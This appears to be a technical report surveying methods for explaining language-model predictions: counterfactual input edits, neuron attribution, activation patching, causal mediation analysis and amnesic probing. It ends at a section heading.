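# Counterfactual and knowledge-attribution methods for explaining neural network behaviour

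## Background: facts, neurons and interventions

Counterfactual analysis, knowledge attribution and causal tracing are three ways of explaining why a language model gives the answer it does. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the correct next word is "Seattle". Researchers use counterfactual analysis to look for a change to the input that would change this answer. Knowledge attribution is used to find which neurons, the small computing units inside the model, raised the probability of "Seattle". Causal tracing is used to find which internal states carried the information about the Space Needle to the point where the model produces its next word.

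The three questions can have different answers. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" would presumably change the model's answer to Paris. This would show that the model uses the landmark's name, but not which part of the network links the name to the city.

Knowledge attribution here means scoring neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat finding the training documents behind an answer as a separate subject, training-data attribution.

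### How a prompt becomes a next word

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Space Needle" takes at least two), and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers known as its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to what is already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any one position, in the notation of Meng and colleagues slightly simplified:

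h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the state of the stream after layer l, a(l) is the update from attention, and m(l) is the update from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which many papers call the "feed-forward layer".

Attention moves information between positions. In a model that predicts the next word, each attention head reads the streams at the current position and all earlier ones, computes a weight for each, and writes a weighted mixture into the current stream. The MLP layer processes each position separately. The model computes its prediction from the stream at the last token, "downtown", which initially contains no information about the landmark, so any information from "Space Needle" must reach it through attention. The model could link the landmark to its city before that transfer, while processing the landmark's name, or after it, at the last token. Much of the later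 argument about where facts are located depends on which of these happens.

Inside the MLP layer, one matrix expands the stream vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number in the result, and a second matrix shrinks the vector back to its original size. A neuron is one coordinate of the expanded middle stage, and its activation is its value on a given input. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT-base for neurons tied to particular facts. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all.

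Neurons make better units of analysis than the coordinates of the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. If one matrix follows another with nothing in between, one can rotate the coordinates after the first and undo the rotation before the second without changing the output, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. The nonlinear function removes that freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found that the sets of neurons needed to account for the behaviour were about a hundred times smaller than the equivalent sets of MLP output coordinates. Still, a neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to humans, which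 Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity. A neuron that scores highly for "Seattle" may therefore have many other functions too.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The choice between logits and probabilities matters when dividing credit among components. Because the stream is a sum and the final matrix is linear, the components' contributions to a logit add up if the model's normalisation steps are held fixed, but their contributions to a probability do not. Suppose "Seattle" had only one serious rival. With equal logits it would get 50%, with a lead of 2 it would get 88%, and with a lead of 4 it would get 98%. The first increase of 2 in the lead adds 38 percentage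 points, while the second adds only 10.

### Weights and activations

A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights for each prompt. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron as having two weight vectors, one that detects a pattern in the stream and one that the neuron writes back to the stream. The neuron's activation is a single number that determines how strongly it writes on a particular prompt.

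Only the weights persist between prompts, so if the model stores the location of the Space Needle anywhere, it must be there. Knowledge attribution and causal tracing examine activations, where recall takes place, so their evidence about storage is indirect. Meng and colleagues tried to connect the two by tracing activations and then rewriting weights in a single MLP layer to see whether the model's answer would change. A changed weight affects every later run of the model, whereas a changed activation lasts for only one.

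### Facts as triples and blanks

To study recall over thousands of facts, researchers write each one as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They use a template to turn the triple into a sentence, then leave out the object to make a cloze prompt, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) credits the cloze procedure to a 1953 work by Taylor.

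Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, made fill-in-the-blank queries the standard test of factual knowledge in language models. They define a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing object. Their LAMA benchmark uses one handwritten template for each relation in its main fact collections, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and measures how highly the model ranks the correct answer among about 21,000 candidate words. The answer must be a single token, which excludes many facts.

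A model that fails the test may still have stored the fact. Petroni and colleagues found that rewording a relation sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it, and they regard their scores as a lower bound. A model can also pass without having stored the fact, since always naming the most common object for a relation will sometimes give the right answer. The researchers therefore report that strategy's score for comparison.

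The type of model also matters, because BERT sees the words on both sides of the blank, while GPT-style models see only those before it. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what GPT-style models recall. Meng and colleagues use prompts that stop just before the object, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In any format, an explanation of the model's answer initially applies only to the wording tested. A separate test is needed to see whether the same neurons matter when the question goes from the city to the landmark.

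### MLP layers as key-value memories

The habit of looking for facts in MLP layers owes a lot to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. These layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and their formula closely resembles that of a key-value memory, a device that compares an input with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values attached to them. Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP layer is

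m = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …, where nᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The vector x is the layer's input from the stream. The key kᵢ holds the weights that lead into neuron i, the value vᵢ holds the weights that lead out of it, and f is the nonlinear function. The product x · kᵢ is large when the input points in the direction of the key. The neuron thus responds to a pattern and adds the fixed vector vᵢ to the stream, scaled by the strength of the response. On this picture, a neuron might respond to mentions of the Space Needle and add a vector that raises the logit of "Seattle".

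The formula is true of the architecture, but Geva and colleagues offered a conjecture about what it means: that keys stand for recognisable patterns, and values for what tends to follow them. They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 of its 65,536 keys, they collected the 25 training passages that produced the strongest response and had graduate students look for anything the passages shared. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

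The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues read each value vector as a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but too low to suggest that a typical neuron holds an answer. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron in it.

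The patterns that Geva and colleagues report are phrases and topics rather than facts about named things. Dai and colleagues went further, hypothesising that MLP memories store factual knowledge and that particular neurons express it. Meng and colleagues also modelled the MLP as a memory, but instead of treating each neuron as a separate entry, they treated the activations of many neurons together as the key. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, still lists the encoding of knowledge in these layers as a hypothesis.

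Newer models such as Llama 3 compute a neuron's activation slightly differently, as the product of two terms, one of which works as a gate. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the key-value reading to such models too. They found neurons about as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into readable parts. This result supports using neurons as units of study but does not settle whether they store facts.

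*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account, in which subject embeddings store the facts and the MLP layer selects among them. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's embedding came to resemble a sum of vectors, one for each of its attributes, and the MLP layer picked out the attribute that the relation called for. They then froze the MLP layer and wrote newly invented facts into new subject embeddings. The model answered many questions about these facts without further training, which would have been impossible if the MLP layer were only a lookup table of the old facts. In large pretrained models, they showed only that a linear map can read attributes off the subject's representation, so the causal evidence so far comes from the small models. If the account also holds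 in large models, a neuron with a high score for "Seattle" may be selecting a city that the residual stream already contains.

### Interventions, baselines and localisation

An intervention sets an input or an activation to a chosen value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. It can show whether a neuron affects an answer, which observation alone cannot, since a neuron might be active every time the model answers "Seattle" and still have no influence on the answer. If setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 80% to 50%, the neuron affected the model's output on that prompt. Swapping the landmark in the text is also an intervention, because it changes the input.

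The size of the difference depends on the baseline, the reference value used to measure a component's contribution. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.1 on the Space Needle prompt and averages 3.0 over ordinary text. It appears to contribute a lot relative to a baseline of zero and almost nothing relative to its own average, because its activation is similar on every prompt. Neither figure is wrong, but only the second isolates what is special about this prompt. The neuron's activation may also seldom be zero, in which case setting it to zero puts the model into a state it would not reach by itself. Arora and colleagues use the average in their main tests partly for that reason.

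Localisation is the claim that a behaviour or fact depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. It can be true of some behaviours and not others. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, traced the choice of a vowel-initial word after "an" to six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the six changed the probability of the model's top choice by 42 percentage points on average. Removing all but four of the other 86,010 neurons in those layers changed it by only 8 points; the four they kept matter across many kinds of prompt. But their search, which allowed groups of up to 128 neurons, found a group that accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of prompts.

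Factual recall seems less compact than the grammar of "an". In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. For most facts, several layers had to process the subject before the model could answer, often with unneeded layers between them. Most facts could also be retrieved through at least one alternative set of layers. This makes negative results harder to interpret. If a researcher disables one component and the model still answers "Seattle", the component may have been irrelevant, or the model may have used another route.

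## Changing the input to explain a prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a model's input that changes its output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can check the income figure, contest the decision or try to earn more without knowing how the model works. The idea draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed "what if" statements by considering what happens in the possible world most like ours where the "if" part is true.

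### Finding the nearest input that changes the output

Whereas training adjusts a network's weights, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. Given an original input x and a desired output y′, they look for the new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new input. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and is zero when f(x′) matches it. The second term, d, is the distance between the new input and the original. The number λ weights the penalty relative to the distance. In practice, one solves the problem for a small λ, then repeatedly raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to the target.

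Suppose a lender's model multiplies income in thousands of pounds by 0.02 and years in the current job by 0.05, adds the results, and approves the loan if the total is at least 1. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two years in the job scores 0.7. Raising the income to £45,000 would bring the score to 1, and so would staying in the job for six more years. To decide which change is smaller, the lender needs a way to compare pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data points from their median, and add the results. If that deviation is £10,000 for income and three years for time in the job, the income change has a distance of 15/10 = 1.5 and the job change a distance of 6/3 = 2, so the income change is smaller and is used as the explanation.

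In the same example, the best solution approaches an income of £45,000 as λ grows. At λ = 10, it is only £32,500, with a score of 0.75, because raising the income further would increase the distance by more than it reduced the penalty. At λ = 100, the best income is £43,750, with a score of 0.975.

The explanation also depends on the choice of distance. If time in the job had a deviation of five years instead of three, the job change would have a distance of 1.2 and would become the explanation. If the lender kept the original deviations but squared the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest solution would change both features, to £39,600 and about 4.2 years. Adding absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanations are shorter.

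Wachter and colleagues compared two ways of measuring distance on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One white student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared differences, the counterfactual that made the prediction average had an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. With absolute differences scaled by the deviation, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. For both black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race.

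A counterfactual can be close to the original input and still not be a useful explanation. In image classifiers, changing many pixels too slightly for a person to notice can switch the label. Finding these adversarial perturbations is essentially the same optimisation problem as finding a counterfactual, but people learn very little from them. Wachter and colleagues suspect that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual must be a possible input as well as a close one.

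### Editing text

Text can't be changed in small steps the way a number such as income can, because a point between the embeddings of two tokens, such as "terrible" and "great", generally corresponds to no token. Researchers therefore have to search through discrete edits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 230-token film review allows about 11.5 million replacements of a single token and about 66 trillion replacements of two. Most of these would turn the review into nonsense.

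Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, narrow the search by using a second language model to generate fluent candidate edits. They call this second model the editor and the model being explained the predictor. For film reviews, the predictor was a version of RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) trained to label reviews positive or negative. The editor was T5, whose original training included filling gaps in text.

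The method first trains the editor to produce wording that fits a given label. For each training review, it computes the gradient of the predictor's score for the label with respect to each token's embedding, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a slight change in that embedding. It then masks the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients, and the editor learns to fill the gaps from the remaining text and the label.

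To explain a prediction, the method again masks the tokens with the largest gradients, but now gives the editor the opposite label. The editor generates 15 versions of the review, and the predictor labels each one. A binary search varies the share of masked tokens, up to 55%, to find one just large enough to change the label. If no version succeeds, the three that came closest go into another round of editing, with a maximum of three rounds.

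On film reviews, this procedure always changed the predictor's label and altered 17% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded in 92% of cases and altered 33% of the words. Ross and colleagues checked fluency by measuring how well a standard T5 model could predict the words of each text, and found that the edited texts were about as predictable as the originals. When they masked random tokens instead of those with large gradients, the average edit to a film review grew from 17% to 26% of the words. The method is slow, taking about 15 seconds per review, and it cannot guarantee that an edit is minimal, since part of the edit might have been enough to change the label.

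One edit changed "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of a glowing review, and the predictor's label went from positive to negative, though a human reader would still call the review positive. A counterfactual explanation has to change the model's label, whether or not the new label is correct, and here the wrong label exposed a flaw in the predictor. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that changed no more than 5% of the text. Numerical ratings were among the tokens the editor removed or inserted most often relative to their frequency, which suggests that the predictor sometimes relied on the score and ignored the rest of the review.

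### Measuring the effect of a concept

A single edit shows that one prediction can change. To measure how much a broader concept such as food quality matters, researchers need many pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. Ordinary reviews rarely come in such pairs, and a restaurant with good food may well have good service too, so comparing average ratings would mix the two effects.

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write counterfactual versions of 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each one said about food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving everything else alone. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers rated each text from one to five stars, and five judged what it said about each aspect. In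 99% of cases, the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

The effect of an edit is the model's output for the edited review minus its output for the original:

effect = f(review with the new value) − f(review with the old value)

Averaging over many pairs gives the effect of the concept. Abraham and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict the star rating. Changing the food from bad to good raised the model's prediction by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. Changing the service raised the model's prediction by 1.42 stars but the human ratings by only 0.98. For ambiance, the increases were 1.27 and 0.93. The model seems to have given service and ambiance more weight than people did.

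Measured effects of this kind can be used to test methods that estimate a concept's effect without seeing the edited text. Abraham and colleagues scored six such methods by how far their estimates were from the measured changes in output. They also included a very simple baseline, which finds another real review with the aspect labels that the edited review would have, and subtracts the model's output for the original from its output for that review. The baseline did best overall. Among the methods it beat was TCAV, which looks for a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to the concept. The comparison was not quite even, because the baseline used predicted labels for every aspect of the review and TCAV did not. Still, finding a concept inside a model is evidently not enough to tell how much the concept affects the output.

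### Validity, minimality and plausibility

Researchers generally want a counterfactual to be valid (the output changes), minimal (the edit is no larger than necessary) and plausible (the edited input could occur in reality). These goals can conflict. Replacing an entire review with a glowing one makes the label positive but doesn't show which words mattered. Smaller edits are more informative, but the smallest edit that changes the label is an adversarial perturbation, which may be implausible.

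Plausibility can require a larger edit. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a rise in income may be realistic only with a change of career. The workers who edited restaurant reviews had to write natural text, and they often rewrote much of a review to change one aspect. The distribution of their edit sizes had peaks at about 28% and 77%, where 100% is a complete rewrite. The right balance between plausibility and a small edit depends on the purpose. A borrower needs a change that is achievable, whereas an engineer may learn more from a tiny, odd edit such as changing "7/10" to "4/10".

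A single prediction can have many valid counterfactuals. A classifier's answer changes at a boundary between inputs, and there is usually more than one way to reach it. The applicant in the lending example could earn more, stay longer in the job or do some of both. The edit also depends on the target answer. One reading question that Ross and colleagues used is about how a family will travel, and the edit that changes the model's answer from "by train" to "on foot" would not change it to "by car". Searches with different random starting points can also end at different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

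Ross and colleagues measured how much valid edits can differ. They took 76 film reviews for which a human edit had changed the predictor's label and ran their own method on the same reviews. The method also changed the label every time, but it changed only 30% of the words that the humans had changed.

A feature may therefore matter even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The counterfactuals for the white law students did not alter their race, although the network clearly used race. Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. If a review contains both "10/10" and "a masterpiece", and either is enough for a positive label, deleting just one does not change the label.

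### Asking a model for its own counterfactuals

A language model can also write the edit itself. This takes little compute and requires no access to the weights, but to do it well the model must predict how it would answer a question it has not yet been given. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this ability in seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

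With ordinary text, no one can tell whether an edit is the smallest possible, so Mayne and colleagues built three small datasets that contain every combination of a few features. In one, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, given only age and education. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible people. Asking a model about all of them shows exactly where its answer changes, and hence which counterfactual is nearest to each person. The researchers then asked the model for a counterfactual to each of its answers and tested the result in a fresh conversation.

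When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, 97% of the models' suggestions on the income task were valid, but only 2.9% across all three tasks were the nearest possible. The suggestions often changed the input much more than necessary. In the house-price task, when o3 had to bring a house above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the share of nearest counterfactuals rose to 14.9%, but validity on the income task fell to 36% because most of the edits were too small to change the answer.

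The evidence did not support some simple explanations for the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so unstable answers were not the main cause. Trouble measuring distance could not explain o3's failures, because o3 picked the nearest of four options in all 1,000 trials. The researchers examined 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found none in which the model tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised validity on the house-price task only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

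On harder tasks, a model may fail for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise an arithmetic problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would be 25. The model changed a starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, but it answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25. On school mathematics problems of this kind, most of the seven models they tested produced valid counterfactuals less than 10% of the time, and poor arithmetic could account for much of that. The models did considerably better on these problems when the original question and answer were still in the conversation, so a fair test needs a new conversation.

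Results on film reviews are more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. With a basic prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own label on 3% of film reviews, compared with 82% for the largest Llama model and 94% for the largest Qwen model. Across film reviews and a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model already had 27 billion parameters. The two studies' tasks also make different demands. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would sway almost any sentiment classifier, so a model can succeed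 on film reviews without knowing where its own decision boundary lies.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to list the decisive words before editing. In 15 of 20 comparisons, this prompt produced the edits that best matched the evidence human annotators had marked. But it did not reliably make the edits more valid. For the largest Qwen model, validity on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%.

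Training can ease the conflict between validity and minimality. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters write several edits of each text. They scored each edit by whether it changed the label, by what margin, and how much of the text it altered. They then trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring edit to the lowest. On topic classification in seven languages, validity was a relative 12.6% higher than with step-by-step prompting, and the edits did not become larger. The failure rate remained high. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, average validity rose from 62% to 68% on one dataset and from 53% to 60% on the other.

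A less demanding test is whether a model's ordinary explanation helps someone else predict its answer to a slightly different question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran it on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew 7,000 pairs of similar cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

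gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is one third. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information about how they would respond to a changed input. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car continue straight on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it had the car swerve into the men.

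### What a change of input leaves open

A counterfactual test assumes that the edit changes only what the researcher intended. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" changes the city, but also the country and perhaps the number of tokens. If the model's answer changes, any of these differences could be responsible. Swapping in another Seattle landmark would be a useful check, since the answer should stay the same. The test also assumes that the model processes the edited text as it does ordinary text, so plausibility matters even when the researcher isn't trying to give advice.

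Even a perfect edit to the input tests the model only as a whole. If two networks give identical answers to every prompt, the same counterfactuals are valid for both, even if one links the Space Needle to Seattle before attention moves the information to the last token and the other does so afterwards. The method of Ross and colleagues looks inside the predictor to compute gradients, but uses them only to choose which words to edit. To learn which layers or neurons make the link, researchers have to change activations, and they can take the replacement values from a run on an edited prompt.

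## Changing internal activations to explain a prediction

Researchers can change an activation by replacing it with zero, an average, or a value from an unrelated text or a nearly identical prompt. The same neuron can look essential with one replacement and irrelevant with another.

### Choosing the replacement value

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains patching with the prompts "The manager", which should be followed by "is", and "The managers", which should be followed by "are". The researcher first runs the model on "The managers" and stores a neuron's activation at the last word. The researcher then runs it on "The manager" and measures how far the logit of "is" exceeds that of "are", before running "The manager" again and replacing the neuron's activation with the stored one. If the logit difference shrinks, the neuron was helping the model match the verb to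 a singular subject.

Suppose two neurons each add half of their activation to that lead. The first responds to singular nouns. Its activation is 4 on "The manager", 1 on "The managers" and 2 on average over ordinary text. The second responds to the word "manager" in either form, so its activation is 4 on both prompts, but it averages only 0.2 over ordinary text. In an unrelated sentence, the activations happen to be 3 and 0. The lead of "is" on "The manager" would then fall by these amounts:

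| Replacement value | Singular-noun neuron | "Manager" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 2 |
| Average over ordinary text | 1 | 1.9 |
| Value from the unrelated sentence | 0.5 | 2 |
| Value from "The managers" | 1.5 | 0 |

Only the patch from "The managers" shows that the second neuron boosts "is" equally for singular and plural subjects and so doesn't help the model choose the right verb.

Zero ablation assumes that a component contributes nothing when its activation is zero. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) object that zero has no inherent meaning for an activation. If a component's activation is rarely zero, setting it to zero may change the output because later layers receive an unfamiliar input rather than because information is missing. The objection is weaker for units whose activations are usually zero. Mueller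 gives the features of sparse autoencoders as an example, and the same is true of neurons in MLP layers whose nonlinear function sets negative inputs to zero.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of texts, on the assumption that this average is neutral. The result therefore depends on which texts are used. If they all have singular subjects, the average still carries the information that the subject is singular, and the ablation may have no effect. The average can also be a value that the component never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of all prompts and at 6 on the other half has a mean of 3.

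Resampling ablation replaces an activation with one the model produced on an unrelated text. It assumes that this text carries no relevant information. A given text might happen to have a singular subject, so it makes sense to average the effect over many such texts.

These three kinds of ablation remove everything a component carries, relevant or not. Mueller and colleagues point out that ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely without revealing anything general about how the model matches verbs to subjects. Patching from a minimally different prompt is more precise, but it finds only the components that respond to the chosen contrast. It works best when there are two possible answers, and researchers have to write the pairs of prompts carefully. In the Space Needle example, a researcher has to choose another landmark, and a component that separates Seattle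 from Paris may not separate Seattle from Portland. In the journal version of the survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) also list added noise, which causal tracing uses, and warn that each choice will pick out different components.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect according to the route it takes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the whole difference it makes to the disease. Its indirect effect is the part that passes through the aspirin, the mediator, and its direct effect is the part that does not.

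Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models by treating a model's components as mediators. They studied gender bias, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. The ratio of "he" to "she", which they call y, was therefore 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 2.4% and 31.5%, and y rose to 13.1. If z is the activation of the component under study, the three effects are

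total effect = y("man") / y("nurse") − 1

direct effect = y("man", with z from the "nurse" run) / y("nurse") − 1

indirect effect = y("nurse", with z from the "man" run) / y("nurse") − 1

The total effect here is about 93. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the prompt and changes only z, which is the same as patching from a minimally different prompt. If the patch raised y from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1, or roughly 1% of the total. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in a linear model but not necessarily in a neural network, although Vig and colleagues found that the sum came close for attention heads.

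The researchers averaged the effects over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small but only 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training. They then patched individual coordinates of each layer's output at the profession word. (They call these coordinates neurons, but this report uses that word for units inside the MLP layer.) In GPT-2 small, patching 4% of the coordinates matched the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of those were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

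To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them. The result was less clear in a large version of BERT, where the effect looked concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the answers and spread out under another.

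Individual scores can be a poor guide to joint effects. In GPT-2 small, the separate indirect effects of all the coordinates added up to 4.0, while patching them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the coordinates reinforce one another. But part of the gap may come from their measure, because a ratio of two probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between the logits. Suppose ten components each add 0.5 to the logit of "he" and do not interact. Their separate effects are 0.65 each, or 6.5 in total, but their joint effect is 147. Vig and colleagues report, though, that their results hold under other measures of bias.

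### Removing a concept from a representation

Patching neurons one at a time can miss a concept that is spread over many of them. Researchers often look for such concepts with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the model's activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations contain information about parts of speech, but the model may never use that information.

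Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's representations and checking whether the model became worse at predicting words. They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property. The classifier's weights pick out certain directions in the representation, and the researchers removed whatever lay along them. For a representation h and a single direction w of length 1, the result is

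h′ = h − (h · w)w

They then trained a new classifier on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated the process until a classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure, iterative nullspace projection, amounts to zero-ablating directions instead of neurons.

Elazar and colleagues found that being able to decode a property from BERT was weak evidence that BERT needed it. A probe on BERT's final layer could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%, while removing part of speech lowered it to 62%. Across the six properties they studied, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

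In those tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 57% to 33%. Accuracy fell most for grammatical words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" where it had predicted "and" before the removal.

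Removing almost anything from a representation can do harm, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. For part of speech, removing random directions left accuracy at 90%, which suggests that the part-of-speech information itself mattered. The comparison was much less convincing for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role. Removing them took out 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions and cut accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12%.

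Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions harmed predictions more than removing the property did. They then tried two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average representation of words with that label and the average for all other words. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. For dependency labels, accuracy fell from 94% to 79% with mean projection and to 87% with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use grammatical roles to predict words, but much less than the original drop of 87 percentage points suggested.

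Even a precise removal leaves some doubt about what the model has lost. These methods remove only information that a linear classifier can read, and later layers may rebuild the property from the rest. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate. A removed direction may also carry other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If the model's accuracy recovers, the missing labels can account for the drop. For part of speech it recovered fully, but for dependency labels it reached only 74%.

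### Pearl's three levels

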